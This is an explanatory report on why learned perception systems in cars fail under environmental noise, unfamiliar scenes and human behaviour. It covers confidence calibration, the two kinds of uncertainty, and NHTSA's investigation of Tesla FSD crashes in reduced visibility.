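# How Learned Perception Systems Fail on the Road: Environmental Noise, Unfamiliar Scenes and Human Behaviour

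## How a learned perception system works, and three reasons it can be unsure

A learned perception system is software that turns a vehicle's sensor data into a description of the scene around it, including where the road runs, what else is on it, and how fast each thing is moving. Its main component is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers adjust these values until the network's output closely matches a set of labelled or recorded examples. The network learns to recognise a pedestrian from these examples, not from hand-written rules, so its reliability depends on how closely the road ahead resembles the examples.

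Learned perception systems run in ordinary cars that help with steering and braking, and in driverless taxis. Apart from deliberate attacks, three things can make their output doubtful. Environmental noise is anything in the surroundings, such as glare, fog, dust, rain or darkness, that removes or corrupts information before it reaches the network. An unfamiliar scene is one unlike the examples the network learned from. Finally, people sometimes act in ways the software did not predict, even when it described the scene correctly. These causes affect the system at different points, which are easiest to see by following a single camera frame through the car.

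### From a camera frame to a steering command

A car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h, with a cyclist ahead beside a row of parked vans. Light passes through the lens of the car's camera, and an image sensor records brightness and colour at millions of points. The resulting frame is a grid of numbers without distances or labels identifying the objects.

Detection comes next. The network marks the regions of the image that probably hold an object, usually by drawing a box around each. Classification gives each box a label, such as "cyclist" or "van", and many networks do both jobs in one pass. Tracking links the box in this frame to boxes in earlier frames. At thirty frames a second, the car travels a little under half a metre between frames. Without tracking, the software would treat the cyclist in each frame as a new object and couldn't estimate the cyclist's speed. Trajectory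 prediction then forecasts where the cyclist and everyone else will be over the next few seconds. Planning combines those forecasts with a map and the car's own position. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the output of planning as a timed series of waypoints for the car to follow. A control layer converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this sequence as the classical design, in which engineers can test and replace each stage separately. Its weakness is that stages typically pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from building up across the stages in real time. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a perception stage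 that labels a pedestrian as a traffic cone. If the planner receives only the label, it cannot account for any uncertainty in it, and the car may do something dangerous because the planner treats the label as certain. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the car does not respond.

Newer designs separate the stages less clearly. Since version 12 in 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, has used a single network to turn camera images into vehicle controls, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a design in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass rich learned signals to one another and are trained together, but also output explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate layer on the vehicle checks each planned trajectory. The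 stages are still a good description of the work any driving system must do, but with a single network, an investigator may find no separate forecast to inspect after a crash.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records light that the surroundings give off or reflect. The system relies on cameras for colour and for anything written or painted, such as traffic signals and temporary signs, but a camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser light and uses the reflections to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points showing the size, shape and distance of objects. Waymo (2021) reports that its lidar has a range of up to 300 metres in all lighting conditions. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. It gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed instantly and keeps working in rain, fog and snow.

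Sensor fusion combines these measurements into one estimate of the scene. A scene is ambiguous when its sensor data fit more than one interpretation. For example, a stop sign in a camera image may be real, a reflection in a shop window, or a picture on the back of a bus, and the pixels alone may not be enough to tell which. Waymo uses this example to argue for lidar, since measured depth can show when there is no free-standing sign.

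Weather can still interfere with perception when a car has extra sensors. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that raindrops, road grime and ice can trouble the cameras on conventional cars. It fits cleaning systems to its own cars and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. It also reports having re-engineered its lidar to penetrate weather better and to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs, which implies that lidar also has problems in these conditions. These are the company's statements about its own hardware, so they are better evidence of what each sensor is for than of how well it performs. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, on the reasoning that enough driving data can make up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the cost. Fog therefore poses a different problem for Tesla's cars than for Waymo's.

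### Who has to notice the mistake

The consequences of an error also depend on whether a person is supposed to catch it. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, which it calls driver support, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver watches the road and the system and corrects the system when it acts wrongly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it cannot continue. Driverless operation means that the vehicle is empty or the people in it are only passengers, though remote staff may still advise the system. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over and waits until a remote assistant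 looks through its cameras and identifies the object as an empty bag.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tells buyers that every car on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention. This includes cars with a system such as Tesla's, which can carry out an entire trip while the driver only watches. In a supervised car, a perception error leads to a crash when the driver also fails to correct it in time. A driverless car has no driver to correct the error, so its software must either be right or detect that it may be wrong.

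Designers limit how often that question arises by defining an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Keeping a vehicle within its domain is harder than it sounds because some conditions change within seconds. A highway system that requires visible lane lines, for example, may reach a stretch where they have faded. SAE's standard lets the system continue briefly by other means, such as following the car in front, and relies on the system to determine when the change is serious enough to hand over control or stop. The domain therefore protects people only if the software can detect that the car has left it.

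### How a network produces a confidence score

For each detected object, the classification stage first computes one raw score per label. These scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual form. If $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, its share is

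$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and the sum runs over all the labels. The label with the largest share becomes the network's answer, and that share is its confidence score.

Suppose a network has three labels, pedestrian, cyclist and car, and computes raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 93.6% for pedestrian, 4.7% for cyclist and 1.7% for car. The network outputs the label "pedestrian" with a confidence score of 0.94.

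If a deer appears in front of the camera, the network still assigns it one of the three labels. The shares must sum to one, because the formula divides by their total, and no share is set aside for "none of these". The confidence score cannot fall below a third, the value it takes when all three raw scores are equal. Softmax also responds only to the differences between raw scores, so −6, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same 94%, 5% and 2% as before. Low raw scores for every label might indicate an unfamiliar object, but the confidence score would not show that they were low. Designers can add an "other" label, but the network then needs examples of "other", and nobody can collect examples of everything. Experiments with unfamiliar objects show why they do not reliably produce middling confidence scores either.

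### Missed detections, false alarms and calibration

A detector generates many candidate boxes and discards those that score below a threshold its designers chose. It can fail to report a real object, which is a missed detection, or report an object that is not there, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse. A missed detection may mean that the car does not brake for a person, while a false alarm may make it brake unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end collision.

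A false alarm comes with a confidence score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed detection has none, because there is no box to attach a score to. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that a conventional detector gives no explicit measure of uncertainty for the areas outside its boxes, even though a planner will steer through those areas. In some of the most dangerous cases, there is therefore no ready measure of how confident the system was.

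Confidence scores, where they exist, should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the answers are right. Guo and colleagues give the example that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure miscalibration, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. If a network gets 80 of 100 predictions right at a confidence of 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

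Their experiments made calibration a standard concern. On a common set of small images, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. A simple repair, dividing all the raw scores by one fixed number before applying softmax, often worked well. Dividing the scores in the example above by 2 leaves "pedestrian" as the answer but lowers its confidence from 94% to about 74%. Engineers choose the divisor using labelled examples kept out of training.

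The repair assumes that new inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples, and conditions on the road can easily break that assumption. Guo and colleagues took their training, checking and test images from the same distribution. The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples represent, with their relative frequencies, such as the proportions of sunny streets, wet streets and cyclists. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those examples. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, explains that calibration often fails when conditions move away from the training distribution. A detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can differ between object types, object sizes and parts of the image. The worst case is a blind spot, a kind of input on which the system fails without any sign of doubt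 because training never covered it.

Recalibration also does not restore what the network has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two relevant experiments. In one, Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of road images and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted a detector's scores and tested it on street scenes with added fog. The scores became better calibrated, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Both teams set their thresholds once, on images like those in training, so neither method can guarantee a rate of misses in the new conditions.

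### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularized this distinction for neural networks that process images.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data cannot remove, because the sensors do not record enough information to determine the answer. If fog has reduced a distant object to four grey pixels that fit a pedestrian and a signpost equally well, training on another million labelled images will not help the system tell which it is.

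Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. A network trained without any examples of horse-drawn carriages has this kind of uncertainty when one turns onto the road, even in perfect light.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it, and a lidar return from the figure in the fog might do that. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only with data from a different source. Another year of recordings from dry, sunny streets, for example, will not teach a network about snow. Some researchers would drop both terms altogether, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they now have too many meanings. They are still useful here because aleatoric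 uncertainty calls for better sensing or slower driving, while epistemic uncertainty calls for different training data. Kendall and Gal warn that a system which estimates only aleatoric uncertainty cannot use it to identify inputs unlike its training data.

### Where each source of doubt enters

Environmental noise enters at sensing. Water droplets on a lens, for example, blur part of the image before any software runs, and every later stage works from the blurred image. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty in driving perception, lists rain, fog, snow and sensor blockage among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty, along with distance and objects that hide other objects. Fog causes aleatoric uncertainty by removing detail from the image. If the training examples contained little fog, the network may also handle the remaining detail badly, so the same fog can produce both kinds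 of uncertainty at once.

An unfamiliar scene affects detection and classification, and the uncertainty it causes is mainly epistemic. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The sensors may record it perfectly, the lanes beside it may be clear, and a network may label it "vehicle" with a justifiably high score, but the set of labels doesn't include fire. Waymo's answer is a second model with broader general knowledge, which can signal that the car should take another route. Peng and colleagues mention more ordinary cases, such as ropes, drawbars and objects that fall from other vehicles.

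Human behaviour makes trajectory prediction uncertain. In an example from Waymo's 2021 account, a cyclist riding against the traffic cuts across in front of the car. The system may detect, label and track the cyclist correctly and still forecast the wrong path. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, classes uncertainty from human behaviour as aleatoric. Some of it surely is, since a person at a kerb may not yet have decided whether to cross. But some of it comes from a lack of data. If the recorded examples contain few wrong-way cyclists, adding more would improve the forecast.

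Assigning a real failure to one of these sources takes care, because an error at one stage becomes the input to the next. A bad forecast, for example, may start with a bad label. Peng and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,695 occasions in California road tests in 2020 on which a person took over from the system. The analysis attributed 90% of them to software that was inadequate to the situation. Within that group, planning problems made up 35%, perception 14% and prediction 3%. Some of the planning failures may have begun at an earlier stage, so these shares do not show that perception is a smaller problem than planning.

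The first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, presents the same difficulty. Kendall and Gal attribute it to a perception system that mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and suggest that a high uncertainty estimate might have led to a better decision. Their description fits two different failures. The light may have left too little contrast for any network to find the trailer's edge, or the data may have shown the edge but the network may have been trained on too few examples of a trailer sideways across the road. More training data would fix only the second failure.

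### How US safety filings work

Much of the public evidence about such failures comes from filings with NHTSA, some of which are stronger evidence than others. A preliminary evaluation is the usual first stage of a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how investigators write to the manufacturer for technical documents and incident records, then assess whether there is an unreasonable risk to safety. If they need more information or tests, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which can include inspections and requests to other manufacturers. Opening a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

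A safety recall usually begins when the manufacturer files a Part 573 report, which is due within five working days of when it knew or should have known of a safety defect. The report must describe the defect, the risk, the vehicles affected and the planned remedy, which owners receive free. Many investigations end with a recall before NHTSA reaches a formal conclusion, so the fullest description of what went wrong is often the manufacturer's. In a recall query, NHTSA later examines whether the manufacturer gave owners proper notice and an adequate remedy. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months each for a preliminary evaluation and a recall query, and 18 months for an engineering analysis.

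## Sun glare, fog and dust: crashes of Teslas that drive by camera alone

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility began as a preliminary evaluation and is now an engineering analysis. The cars involved perceive the road through cameras alone, and a human driver supervises them. The investigation now focuses on the cars' degradation detection, software that should detect when the cameras no longer record enough of the scene and then warn the driver or limit the system.

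### From four crashes to 3.2 million vehicles

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each crash happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another led to a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car that struck the pedestrian as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

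Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, almost seven months later. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated or assisted driving. Its deadlines run from when a company learns of a crash, so Tesla was not necessarily late in this case, but it has reported other crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, described in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after finding numerous Tesla reports dated several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash.

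Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the death, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That document closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, after 17 months, about twice NHTSA's target. By then investigators had identified nine crashes, still with one death.

NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including cars from model years 2025 and 2026, and investigators planned to look at six more recent incidents that might be related. They had also changed the alleged defect from a failure of the car's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility, as worded in 2024, to a failure of degradation detection to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The investigation is therefore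 now mainly about whether the car detects when glare or dust impairs its cameras.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about radar, its remedy for glare and the individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. As of early December 2026, the public record contained no answers from Tesla, no recall and no decision to close the investigation. A decision in Tesla's favour on 4 December, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, concerned a separate petition about unintended acceleration. NHTSA aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which for this one means by September 2027.

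### Lost image detail and late warnings

In these crashes, glare, fog or dust degraded the camera images, and the software meant to detect this either failed to do so or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

Sun glare, fog and dust remove information from the camera image, which is the plainest form of environmental noise. Low sun can turn part of an image uniformly white, leaving the network no edges there to detect a car or a person by. Fog and dust reduce the contrast of whatever is behind them. For a car with only cameras, the resulting uncertainty is largely aleatoric.

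Little is public about what FSD detected in the degraded images in the nine crashes. In Tesla's replies, NHTSA investigators found additional crashes, whose number they did not give, in similar surroundings. In these crashes too, the system either did not detect the degradation or gave too little warning. NHTSA also found that in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, a finding it did not make about the original nine. When FSD loses track of a vehicle that earlier frames had shown, software could in principle flag the disappearance as a possible error, but when FSD never detects the vehicle, there is no disappearance to flag and the planner works with an apparently empty road.

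The driver of a supervised car can still take over, but needs time to do so. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before touching the brake. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres. The driver therefore needs the warning at least 109 metres away, or about 3.6 seconds before impact at that speed. If the warning comes only one second before impact, the car hits the stopped vehicle before the driver has begun to brake.

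An attentive driver does not depend entirely on the warning, because low sun and blowing dust are visible from the driver's seat. But the driver cannot tell how much the glare has affected the car's perception, and FSD may have coped with similar glare on many earlier trips. A car that has failed to detect a stopped vehicle holds its lane and speed as it would on an empty road, so most of those 3.6 seconds may have passed before its behaviour looks wrong.

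NHTSA investigators write in the July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A possible reason is automation complacency, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes as people's tendency to become less vigilant when a machine handles routine driving smoothly. A system that works well in clear weather can therefore leave its driver less prepared for fog.

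NHTSA suspects that Tesla's messages make this worse. It asks the company whether 15 public statements imply more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions, in reply to a post whose video said that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The director of NHTSA's defects office had already objected to a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, because they may be incapable of continuous supervision (Topka, 2025). Tesla has since made attention monitoring less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

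A warning is no use in a car without a driver. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### How the car decides that its cameras are failing

Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. A car with radar has an independent check on its cameras. If the radar detects a solid object 80 metres ahead and the images show nothing there, the disagreement is a sign of trouble. With cameras alone, the software must use the images themselves to assess their quality, and a pale, featureless patch could be either sky or glare hiding a lorry.

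NHTSA's July requests suggest that Tesla's software makes this judgement with learned classifiers, which can have blind spots of their own. The agency asks for the training, validation and test data behind two components, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the number of examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust. Dust may obscure detail in the image, and the software may then fail to recognise the loss because it was trained on too few dusty examples. In that case, more data could improve the warning but could not restore the image.

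Investigators also ask how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. They also ask whether the car brakes or slows at that point. A delay at any of these steps shortens the few seconds the driver has to react.

Warning drivers earlier and more often is the obvious remedy, but it can produce many false alarms. Suppose that visibility is dangerously poor for one minute in every 1,000 of driving, and that a detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten would be false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and a car that slowed down for each one would do so needlessly about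 once every 100 minutes. As in object detection, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. NHTSA has asked for details of every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes the alert easier to miss for a driver who is watching the road, as FSD drivers should, though the change might be sensible if most of the alerts were false. NHTSA has requested the studies behind the decision, and Tesla has not made its reasons public.

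According to Tesla's own analysis, the update it began in June 2024 may have affected only three of the nine crashes, had the cars been running it. Even in those three, the effect could have been an alert that came slightly earlier but still too late. NHTSA is concerned about both the detector Tesla first deployed and the updated version. In March 2026 investigators still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

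### The dispute over removing radar

During an investigation opened in 2016, Tesla told NHTSA that its cars used both radar and cameras to decide when to warn of a collision or brake automatically. Tesla began removing the front radar from its cars in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), and Fortune (2021) reported the change alongside the release of FSD version 9 that summer. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that cars could crash when rain or sun blinded the cameras, but he overruled them.

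Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares useful information with random or misleading readings). This is a reasonable argument, because ordinary automotive radar locates objects only coarsely and can confuse a metal sign above the road with a stopped car in the lane. If the cameras are nearly always right, most disagreements between the two sensors will be radar errors. The car will then brake unnecessarily unless its software ignores the radar, in which case the radar is of no use.

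The argument's weakness is that it assumes good camera images. Suppose that in clear light the cameras are wrong about one object in 1,000 and the radar about one in 50, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the cameras are right about 95% of the time, and Musk's reasoning holds. If low sun raises the cameras' error rate to one in five and leaves the radar's unchanged, the radar is right in about 92% of disagreements. Radar could therefore be the most useful sensor on the car during a few minutes of glare, even if it adds noise on most days.

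Taking advantage of this is harder than fitting a radar. The fusion software has to detect when the cameras are impaired so that it can give the radar more weight, and Tesla's detector did not do that in time. A sudden rise in disagreement between the sensors would help with this, but a car with only cameras does not have this signal.

Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Jalopnik replied that a car need not be limited to human senses when better ones are available. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog, so although the analogy may show that driving by sight is possible, it does not show that doing so is safe in those conditions.

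In messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but maintained that no such radar existed. Lambert named existing high-definition radars, and Musk did not respond to that part. Saha (2022), in *Tesla Registers New Radar System, Baffling The Masses Following Contradicting Old Claims*, reported that Tesla had registered a new radar with the US communications regulator. In 2026, NHTSA still described FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

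Radar would not necessarily have prevented the nine crashes. A pedestrian returns a much weaker radar echo than a car, and the outcome would have depended on how the software used it. Controlled tests of sensor fusion are better evidence on this question than the crash files.

### Photon counting and the "Radar Saves Us" document

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it says eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from something close to the image sensor's raw light readings. A camera normally processes those readings into a picture, which can turn very bright areas plain white. Raw readings might preserve the slight differences in brightness that separate a car from the sky behind it. They could not help where the light exceeds the sensor's maximum, or where dust blocks the light from an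 object before it reaches the lens. Tesla's claim could therefore be correct about some glare and still leave the fog and dust crashes unexplained.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, test results, and the hardware and software versions that have it. For each crash, it asks whether the car had photon counting and, if not, whether having it would have improved detection and the system's response. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would help show whether a car could stop in time. In the braking example above, a car that first detected a stopped vehicle at 60 metres could not, even if it braked at once.

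The request that has drawn the most attention is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. Investigators write that the document seems particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system. They ask for the internal communications that discuss it, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design change that affects the alleged defect.

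Electrek infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. If so, it could show that the company knew of a safety gap and a way to close it. But this is a guess, and the document might instead be one engineer's proposal or a set of cases that Tesla later examined and rejected. NHTSA's description is more reliable because its investigators have read the document, and they connect it with the limits of camera-only perception in the conditions of all nine crashes.

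### Missing records and missing miles

Almost none of the underlying evidence is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely blacked out or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) recorded that one of Tesla's responses would have no public version because the company had claimed confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 crash reports, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. In both, the company argues that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents.

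That is a plausible commercial interest, but protecting it prevents outsiders from tracing each failure through the system, because they cannot see the camera images, any confidence scores or the timing of the alerts. Tesla's public crash reports can also lack basic details. After a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, in September 2026, Tesla withheld the description of events, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* (2026). Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a car was running the updated detector.

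The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The count does not cover all crashes in bad weather or darkness, because the July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear for itself, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness.

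Even a complete count would not show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in the same glare or fog, because people crash in those conditions too. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that supervised FSD is seven times safer than manual driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026). His figure does not separate clear conditions from poor ones, and an overall average can hide a large difference between them. Suppose human drivers crash three times as often per mile in poor visibility as in clear conditions, and 1% of all miles are in poor visibility. A system that crashed a tenth as often as people in clear conditions, but twice as often in poor visibility, would still be about six times safer overall. Drivers who switch FSD off when fog appears would improve its average further.

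NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage for each month since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, including manual driving. It did not ask for a breakdown by visibility, so these figures alone will not give a crash rate for glare, fog or dust.

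## Rain, fog and darkness in controlled tests

Researchers can use controlled tests to answer questions that they can't answer from the heavily redacted Tesla files. In a test, they know what was in front of the car and can measure the effect of changing the weather, lighting or software.

### What fog, glare, dirt and darkness do to an image

Fog droplets scatter light out of the straight path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into that path from everywhere else. The object's own light fades with distance while a pale veil builds up in front of it. A law named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder gives the share of contrast that survives over a distance $d$:

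$$\frac{C(d)}{C_0} = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast without fog and $\beta$ measures how strongly each metre of fog scatters light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. With visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, so about 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres and 5% at 100.

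Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat is 60 steps darker than the road behind it on a camera's usual 256-step scale. In this fog, the difference shrinks to about 13 steps at 50 metres and 3 steps at 100 metres. At 100 metres, a few steps of random noise in the image can hide the outline.

The danger therefore depends on speed. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt, including one second to react. At that distance, 46% of the coat's contrast remains. On wet asphalt the same car needs about 51 metres, where 22% remains. The car in the earlier braking example, which needs 109 metres to stop from 67 mph, would have to detect the coat with less than 4% of its contrast left.

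Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background, but glare can eliminate it, even at close range. If low sun makes a lorry and the sky behind it both too bright for the camera's pixels to measure, the camera records the same maximum value for both.

Dirt or a water droplet on the lens blocks or blurs one patch of the image and leaves the rest sharp. The patch stays in the same place from frame to frame and can hide a nearby cyclist as completely as a distant one.

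Camera images are noisier in the dark because each pixel collects fewer photons, the particles of light. Photons arrive at random moments, so a count of $N$ photons varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. The count varies by about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and by 10% for one that collects 100. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies this variation too.

### How lost detail makes a scene ambiguous

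Bayes' rule shows how weaker evidence changes what a system should conclude. In its simplest form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no pedestrian})}$$

Fog can make a detector miss a pedestrian by weakening the visual evidence. Suppose 1% of the image patches a detector examines hold a pedestrian, which gives odds of 1 to 99. In clear air, a patch shows a head, shoulders and moving legs, a pattern 50 times as likely with a pedestrian present as without one. This raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. In fog, the same patch shows an upright grey smear that is only 3 times as likely with a pedestrian present, so the probability is about 3%. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors,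 commonly discards boxes that score below 0.25, so it would keep the clear patch and discard the foggy one.

The 3% score is correct. About three of every 100 such smears are people, so a perfectly calibrated network would give each a score of 0.03. The pedestrian goes unreported because the scene is ambiguous and most things that look like this are not pedestrians.

Location and additional frames can help. At a busy crossing, where perhaps 10% of such patches contain a person, the same smear would imply a 25% chance of a pedestrian. Three independent frames, each favouring "pedestrian" by 3 to 1, would together favour it by 27 to 1 and raise the original 1% to about 21%. But consecutive frames are captured through the same fog, so they partly repeat the same evidence, and the true gain is smaller.

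### The price of missing fewer people

Lowering the threshold would bring the foggy pedestrian back, along with many smears that are not people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* gives a rule for where to stop. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that has probability $p$ of being real costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The designer should therefore keep the box when

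$$p \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For a smear with a 3% probability of being a person, $\lambda$ must be at least 33. A car that reacts to every such smear will react to about 33 shadows and signposts for each person.

The same work measures this trade-off on real images. The researchers took a YOLO detector trained on everyday photographs and looked for the threshold that would limit misses to 20% of the objects in an average image. They tested it on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25% of the objects in an average fog image.

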